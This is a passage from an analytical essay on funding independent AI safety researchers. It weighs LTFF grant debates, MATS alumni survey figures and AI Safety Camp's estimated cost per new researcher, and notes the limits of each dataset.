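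This is awkward for the people Wentworth was addressing. Someone with a new agenda has the best reason to work alone, because no employer shares it, but is also the applicant these funders least wanted. Someone who wants to extend a mentor's agenda has a better chance of a grant but less need of independence, and would probably learn more on the mentor's team if it had room. The funders may have been wrong to prefer the second kind of applicant. A funder who expects visible progress every six months will seldom get an experienced Connector, who, according to yams and colleagues, can change the direction of the whole field but takes a long time to develop and produces little along the way.

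### How the LTFF weighed the personal risks

In the 2020 question session, Gleave said he would hesitate to see a large fraction of people working independently for the long term. He said organisations offered structure and mentorship, and if they were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster. Linda Linsefors, a co-founder of AI Safety Camp, argued that even entry-level jobs were so competitive that a rejection was not strong evidence that the applicant would have done badly. Asya Bergal, another of the fund's managers, agreed and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work.

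In June 2021, Jonas Vollmer (2021) remarked in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* that great grants were hard to find. A commenter called xccf replied that the LTFF's managers were sceptical of independent researchers, and that the evidence contradicted this scepticism. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) had reviewed the fund's early grants, and xccf took its findings to show that the independent researchers had outperformed the organisations. xccf acknowledged that the sample was small, and Sempere had used public information without contacting the grantees.

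Habryka rejected the description, saying he knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers. But he wrote that for some people independent research was "a pretty big trap" that would waste their abilities and give them some bad experiences, so he thought carefully before recommending such a grant. Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, believed the LTFF's highest-rated grant ever had gone to independent research. He said the managers only wanted to avoid paying people to work independently when they might do much better in an organisation.

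xccf thought this was paternalistic, since applicants know their own psychology, interests and options better than a busy grantmaker does. xccf also argued that if the managers feared wasting people's talents, they should have worried more about graduate school, which lasts five to ten times as long. Habryka answered that he was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school, but that the risk does not grow in proportion to the length, because many people quit a PhD that doesn't suit them. xccf then suggested telling grantees that they could stop at any time and return the rest of the money, which Habryka thought the fund had already done a few times. Applicants do know themselves better, but the managers had experience that first-time applicants lack, having seen many of these grants end.

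In 2023 the LTFF paid $40,680 towards the Stanford master's degree of Gabriel Mukobi, the student its managers compared with marginal MATS graduates. They valued the social support of a university and the degree's use as a credential for a PhD or a policy job. They also thought he was more self-motivated than the median MATS graduate and better at finding his own direction, the qualities independent research most requires. He produced several publications, was accepted by four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and finished early enough to leave part of the money unspent. So the LTFF helped someone who seemed unusually well suited to working alone to stay at university instead, partly for the reason Scheurer gave.

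### Supervision, credit and the alternatives

Linsefors did not accept that juniors need a supervisor. Gleave had told her that he might become more enthusiastic about long-term independent research if independent researchers formed flourishing communities. She replied that the founders of the first AI safety organisations had no mentors in the subject and less support than independent researchers now had. In her view, an organisation was "just a crystalized collaboration of previously independent researchers". Her examples are people who succeeded, so they show only that some people can learn without a mentor. She added that she and others were experimenting with looser structures built on personal connections instead of formal employment.

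Several projects have since tried to give independent researchers the support they lack. Meridian, a research centre in Cambridge, England, set up a one-week, in-person programme to help people turn research ideas into funded projects and meet possible collaborators. Those who won grants could then work from its office and get help with visas and accommodation, and Meridian planned to provide mentorship well beyond the first week. Its organisers saw independent projects as a way for people to keep doing research despite the shortage of full-time jobs. A commenter objected that better grant proposals might not be what MATS alumni needed most, and that a lack of coding skills and good publications held people back more. The organisers conceded that they had not designed the programme to fix either problem.

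Whether an employer gives credit for a year of independent research probably depends on the results and on who saw the work. Cunningham's team had a paper on a method that Anthropic was also pursuing. Someone with weaker results needs a person to vouch for them, since employers rely so heavily on references they trust, and a year of working alone doesn't provide any. Working in a shared office may therefore help a researcher's career as much as the mentoring does.

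People who argue about these grants also compare them with different alternatives. Hobbhahn and Scheurer compared them with a job in a good organisation, which makes most other ways of making a living look insecure. But supervised places are scarce too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* put MATS's admission rate close to Harvard's. Wasil was thinking of people who would otherwise join a large AI company, so for him a grant also protected their freedom to judge those companies impartially. Someone in Byrnes's position, with a steady job and some free evenings, can keep both until a funder makes an offer. Someone who has just left MATS with an unfinished project, a mentor who still replies and no job offer has much less to lose by taking a six-month grant.

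## What happened to the people who took the route

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are bad), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Hobbhahn's benchmark was for employers to hire at least half of all MATS scholars straight after the programme. The 49% is not directly comparable, because it includes interns and people who had left MATS up to two years earlier.

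### Choosing independence or settling for it

Only 46% of the alumni replied, which implies that there were about 157 in all and that about 85 did not answer. The 29% of respondents who were independent researchers amounted to 21 people. The true share was 13% (21 of 157) if none of the 85 was an independent researcher, and 68% (106 of 157) if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but it is hard to guess how the people who didn't answer differed from those who did, since both those who had left the field and those busy with a new job had little reason to fill in the form. By the same calculation, the share with a job or internship in alignment was between 22% and 76%.

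The survey also doesn't show how many of the 21 wanted to be independent. Among all respondents, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. MATS did not separate the other 46% of respondents into those who hadn't applied anywhere and those who got no further than the first round. When MATS asked alumni what would help them now, 39% chose job recommendations and 46% chose introductions to research collaborators.

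Alumni gave mixed accounts in their written comments. One planned to work independently through about ten project ideas, starting with the quick ones, and seemed happy with that. Another had found independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they met through MATS had made an enormous difference. A third had been applying for years to any AI safety job that fitted their constraints, and had tried living on short grants but found it "too stressful". MATS selected these comments from a longer list, so they don't indicate how common such experiences are.

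### Five months after the extension

MATS also followed up on the spring 2024 extension, whose 36 scholars had needed outside funding to take part. About five months after it ended, 18 of them answered a survey or gave an interview. Six of the 18 (33%) were doing independent research, four (22%) were in PhD programmes and three (17%) had no paid work. One was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety, and one had co-founded a new organisation, Decode Research.

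MATS reports in its summary that 6% of scholars (one person) had jobs at technical safety organisations, but later says that about 17% (three people) were at "established orgs". It doesn't explain the difference. The categories add up to all 18 scholars if three were at organisations, but to only 16 if one was. So most likely three scholars had found jobs, only one of them at a technical safety organisation. One scholar, probably another of the three, had joined a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models) in a technical role unrelated to safety.

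Most of the scholars had hoped to work on safety at a frontier lab. Several had tried, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do this and succeeded, and at least one who had aimed for a lab was now unemployed. PhD places were easier to get, and two scholars were in their first-choice programmes. In an earlier survey, at the end of the extension, most respondents worried that they lacked the experience for technical jobs, since top labs often asked for three to five years of engineering. Most of those considering independent research also worried about its stability.

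MATS was most concerned about the unemployment figure, but three people out of 18 is far too few to give a reliable rate. One person more or fewer would have changed it by almost six percentage points. Half the cohort did not take part in the follow-up, so the number unemployed among all 36 could have been anything from 3 (8%) to 21 (58%). Even if the 18 were a random sample of everyone who might go through such an extension, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 41%.

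All three people had met the extension's entry requirements, yet five months after it ended none had any income from work or study, which shows that this can happen even to people who have been through a good deal of selection. MATS called this a partial failure to prepare them for what comes afterwards. It blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from a supervised programme into industry, and in some cases insufficient skill. It also said that there were fewer safety jobs than people who wanted them.

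Five months is a short time to judge a career, and some of the six independent researchers were still looking for permanent jobs. MATS has not reported whether they found them.

### What a new researcher costs

AI Safety Camp takes people at an earlier stage, so it is more useful to ask how many of them enter the field at all. Its organisers commissioned a study from the consultancy Arb Research, which published it in 2024. Two of Arb's founders were alumni of the camp. The organisers said that the main evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp, and Holton wrote that he had expected to find that it had changed almost nobody's career.

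Arb looked up the publications of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project itself or anything that grew from it. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, who might well have started publishing anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly turned towards AI safety.

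The word "plausibly" is an important qualification, because Arb had no comparison group. Applicants to AI Safety Camp are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight would surely have found another way into the field. But Arb's filter also excluded any experienced machine learning researcher whom the camp had persuaded to switch to safety, even though that would be a valuable result.

Arb also surveyed alumni of all the camps and got 24 responses, about a tenth of the total. Four respondents thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate was 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Arb estimated the rate at 5 to 10% and gave that range a 70% chance of being right.

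To estimate the cost per researcher, Arb assumed 100 participants a year and used the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. With a $60,000 budget and a 5% rate, the camp would produce five researchers at $12,000 each. With a $300,000 budget and a 10% rate, it would produce ten at $30,000 each. These two figures became the headline range. The middle rows of the table below show all four of Arb's combinations, and the other rows apply the same calculation to the lowest and highest rates in the study.

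| Share of participants who become researchers | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (survey, counting non-respondents as unchanged) | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 21% (everyone who first published after camp) | $2,900 | $14,000 |

The headline range therefore pairs the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high one. That makes sense if a larger budget improves results. It might, since the cheapest version of the camp gave teams no continuing support during their projects, but Arb did not test this. The rates also came from older camps. One of the LTFF's managers felt good about the fund's grants to those camps but recommended against funding a later one because the research leads seemed markedly weaker. The manager did not think the old record was a reliable guide to the new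 camps.

For comparison, Arb used the LTFF's grants database to estimate that the fund paid $53,000 a year per person upskilling and $80,000 a year per working researcher. Arb argued that the camp would have been as cheap or cheaper even if every upskilling grant had produced a researcher who would otherwise never have entered the field.

This comparison overstates the camp's advantage, because $53,000 is the cost of a full year and many upskilling grants were shorter. Keith Wynroe's grant paid almost exactly that rate but lasted five months, so it cost $22,395, which is within the camp's range. Arb acknowledged that the camp and the grants serve people at different stages and complement each other. Someone who counts as a new researcher in Arb's study may have published once after a part-time course, while many of the LTFF's grantees had already been through MATS.

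### Who pays next

Arb argues that the value of a new researcher depends on who pays for their later research. If a university, government or company pays, the charity that funded the training gets years of safety research for the price of the camp. If the same charity has to keep paying, it gains only the difference in value between this researcher's project and the best one it would otherwise have funded.

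If AI Safety Camp trains a researcher for $20,000 who then lives on LTFF grants of $80,000 a year for three years, the total is $260,000, of which training is less than a tenth. That may be a good purchase in a year when the fund has money to spare, but when it is rejecting good applications, the newcomer gets a grant that someone else would have had, and the field has no more funded researchers than before. The camp's alumni relied on a handful of charitable funders for nearly all the grants their projects received, so the second case often applied, at least to those projects.

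Holton still guessed that producing new researchers did slightly more good than giving established ones more money, partly because newcomers can attract outside funding. He thought the answer would change if funding was the field's bottleneck, but in 2024 he could not tell whether it was.

Counting researchers also gives each one equal weight. When the camp appealed for donations, a commenter objected that if a few people produce most of the valuable research, the total value of alumni's later work is a better measure than their number. The commenter looked at the papers that the organisers listed as coming from camp projects and found only two from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. Linsefors replied for the camp that most of its value lay in what participants learned, and that many had published a good deal since. She agreed that a lack of very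 successful alumni would count heavily against the camp. It did have some, but she was less sure how much it had contributed to their success.

Arb did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research, which it considered too hard to assess. But it named Alex Mallen, then at the research group EleutherAI, as the most impactful of the eight. If Mallen's work is worth as much as that of the other seven combined, half the camp's measured benefit depends on whether Mallen would have entered the field anyway.

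### Four in five

Since the 2024 survey, MATS has mostly reported a single percentage. In autumn 2025 it stated that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. It repeated both figures in May 2026. By August it was reporting that 75% of alumni who had graduated before 2026 were working in the field, and still gave 10% for founders. MATS also gives the 75% figure on its website, where it counts work on "alignment, transparency, and security".

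The two percentages cover different people, so the drop does not show that alumni are leaving. If the older graduates stayed at 80%, the 2025 graduates must have been below 75%, perhaps because some had gone back to finish a degree or were still looking for work. Some older graduates may also have left. MATS has not broken the figure down by year or said whether it counts people still on its own extension.

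The 80% figure probably includes independent researchers. In the 2024 survey, MATS added the 49% with jobs or internships to the 29% who were independent, and put the total of 78% at the top of its summary. If MATS calculated the 80% the same way, it measures how many people stayed in the field, and many of them could still have been living on grants.

In autumn 2025, MATS wrote that the 80% included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo and other organisations. By then it had trained about 450 people, including 98 that summer and another cohort earlier in the year, so fewer than about 350 had graduated before 2025. Four fifths of 350 is 280, which leaves fewer than about 80 people, under a quarter of the group, for independent research and everything else. This rough estimate suggests that a smaller share of alumni were independent than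 the 29% of 2024, though the earlier survey was too incomplete to prove a fall.

Critics of safety training also worry that it supplies skilled staff for capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful. MATS has put the ratio of alumni in safety roles to alumni in capabilities roles at 8 to 1, based on career data collected over time, but gave no counts. If 80% work on safety, about 10% work on capabilities. The 2024 survey had found 1.4%, which was one respondent. MATS had first published 7% but corrected it because two of the five people counted came from a later cohort and two others had answered late. The capabilities label was also loose. MATS reported that, of the three alumni from the first four programmes who chose it, one worked on pretraining at Anthropic, another did "alignment and pretraining" there, and the third was involved with start-ups meant to help AI safety. The 8 to 1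 ratio is less flattering to MATS than the survey figure and probably more accurate.

Christopher Clay, who is outside MATS, found a similar retention rate in *Where do AI safety fellows go?* He collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and about 80% seemed to still be in AI safety. Clay called this directional only, because he had worked quickly and relied on AI tools and his own judgement of what counted. He estimated that the profiles covered between a third and a half of all alumni. A commenter pointed out that people who leave the field may stop listing the fellowship, which would make retention look better than it is.

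Clay also found that 6.9% of the MATS alumni had gone on to another fellowship. One reader wondered how many people do this mainly for the money and would prefer a grant.

A more detailed analysis appeared online in May 2026, with no author or publisher named. It uses application records and mentors' evaluations from several MATS cohorts, so it probably comes from someone working for the programme. One part analyses 106 of the 123 responses to an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. The writer warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound. The text presents connections and a stronger CV as the main benefits of MATS, but the most common answer in the table beside it is research or technical skill. The columns on employers overlap without explanation, so they cannot support any conclusion about jobs.

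Among respondents from the fourth to sixth cohorts, 33 of 43 had received funding after MATS, compared with 16 of 63 from the seventh and eighth. The later group had had less time to apply, and the analysis counts a blank answer as no funding. But the drop also came at about the time MATS began paying for the extension itself, which may have meant that fewer graduates needed a grant to finish their projects.

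### From a grant to a later job

The studies of MATS and AI Safety Camp follow people who were trained, whether or not they ever had a grant. There is very little evidence about the grantees themselves. Sempere reviewed 23 LTFF grants from late 2018 and early 2019, at least two years after the fund had made them. Eleven had gone as well as expected or better, six had gone worse, and there was too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36% of the money. Sempere left out five more grants because of a possible conflict of interest.

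Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better, which supports the LTFF's practice of asking for evidence of past work. But these grants predate MATS and funded a wide range of projects, including a YouTube channel and a community centre in Moscow. Sempere also rated projects rather than careers, so an independent researcher who finished a good paper and then left the field could count as a success.

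When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed, neither its managers' *Closing the LTFF* nor EA Funds' announcement of the successor fund gave figures on what LTFF grantees had gone on to do.

None of these studies follows the same people from independent research into a later job. Clay wrote that his data might show how many alumni go into independent research and how many remain in the field after one, two or three years, but he had not yet answered those questions. MATS has the best chance of answering them. In 2024 it was already looking up where each of its alumni had ended up, because the survey was incomplete, and it promised to publish the results separately. The 21 people who were working independently then have had more than two years to find a job, win another grant or give up.
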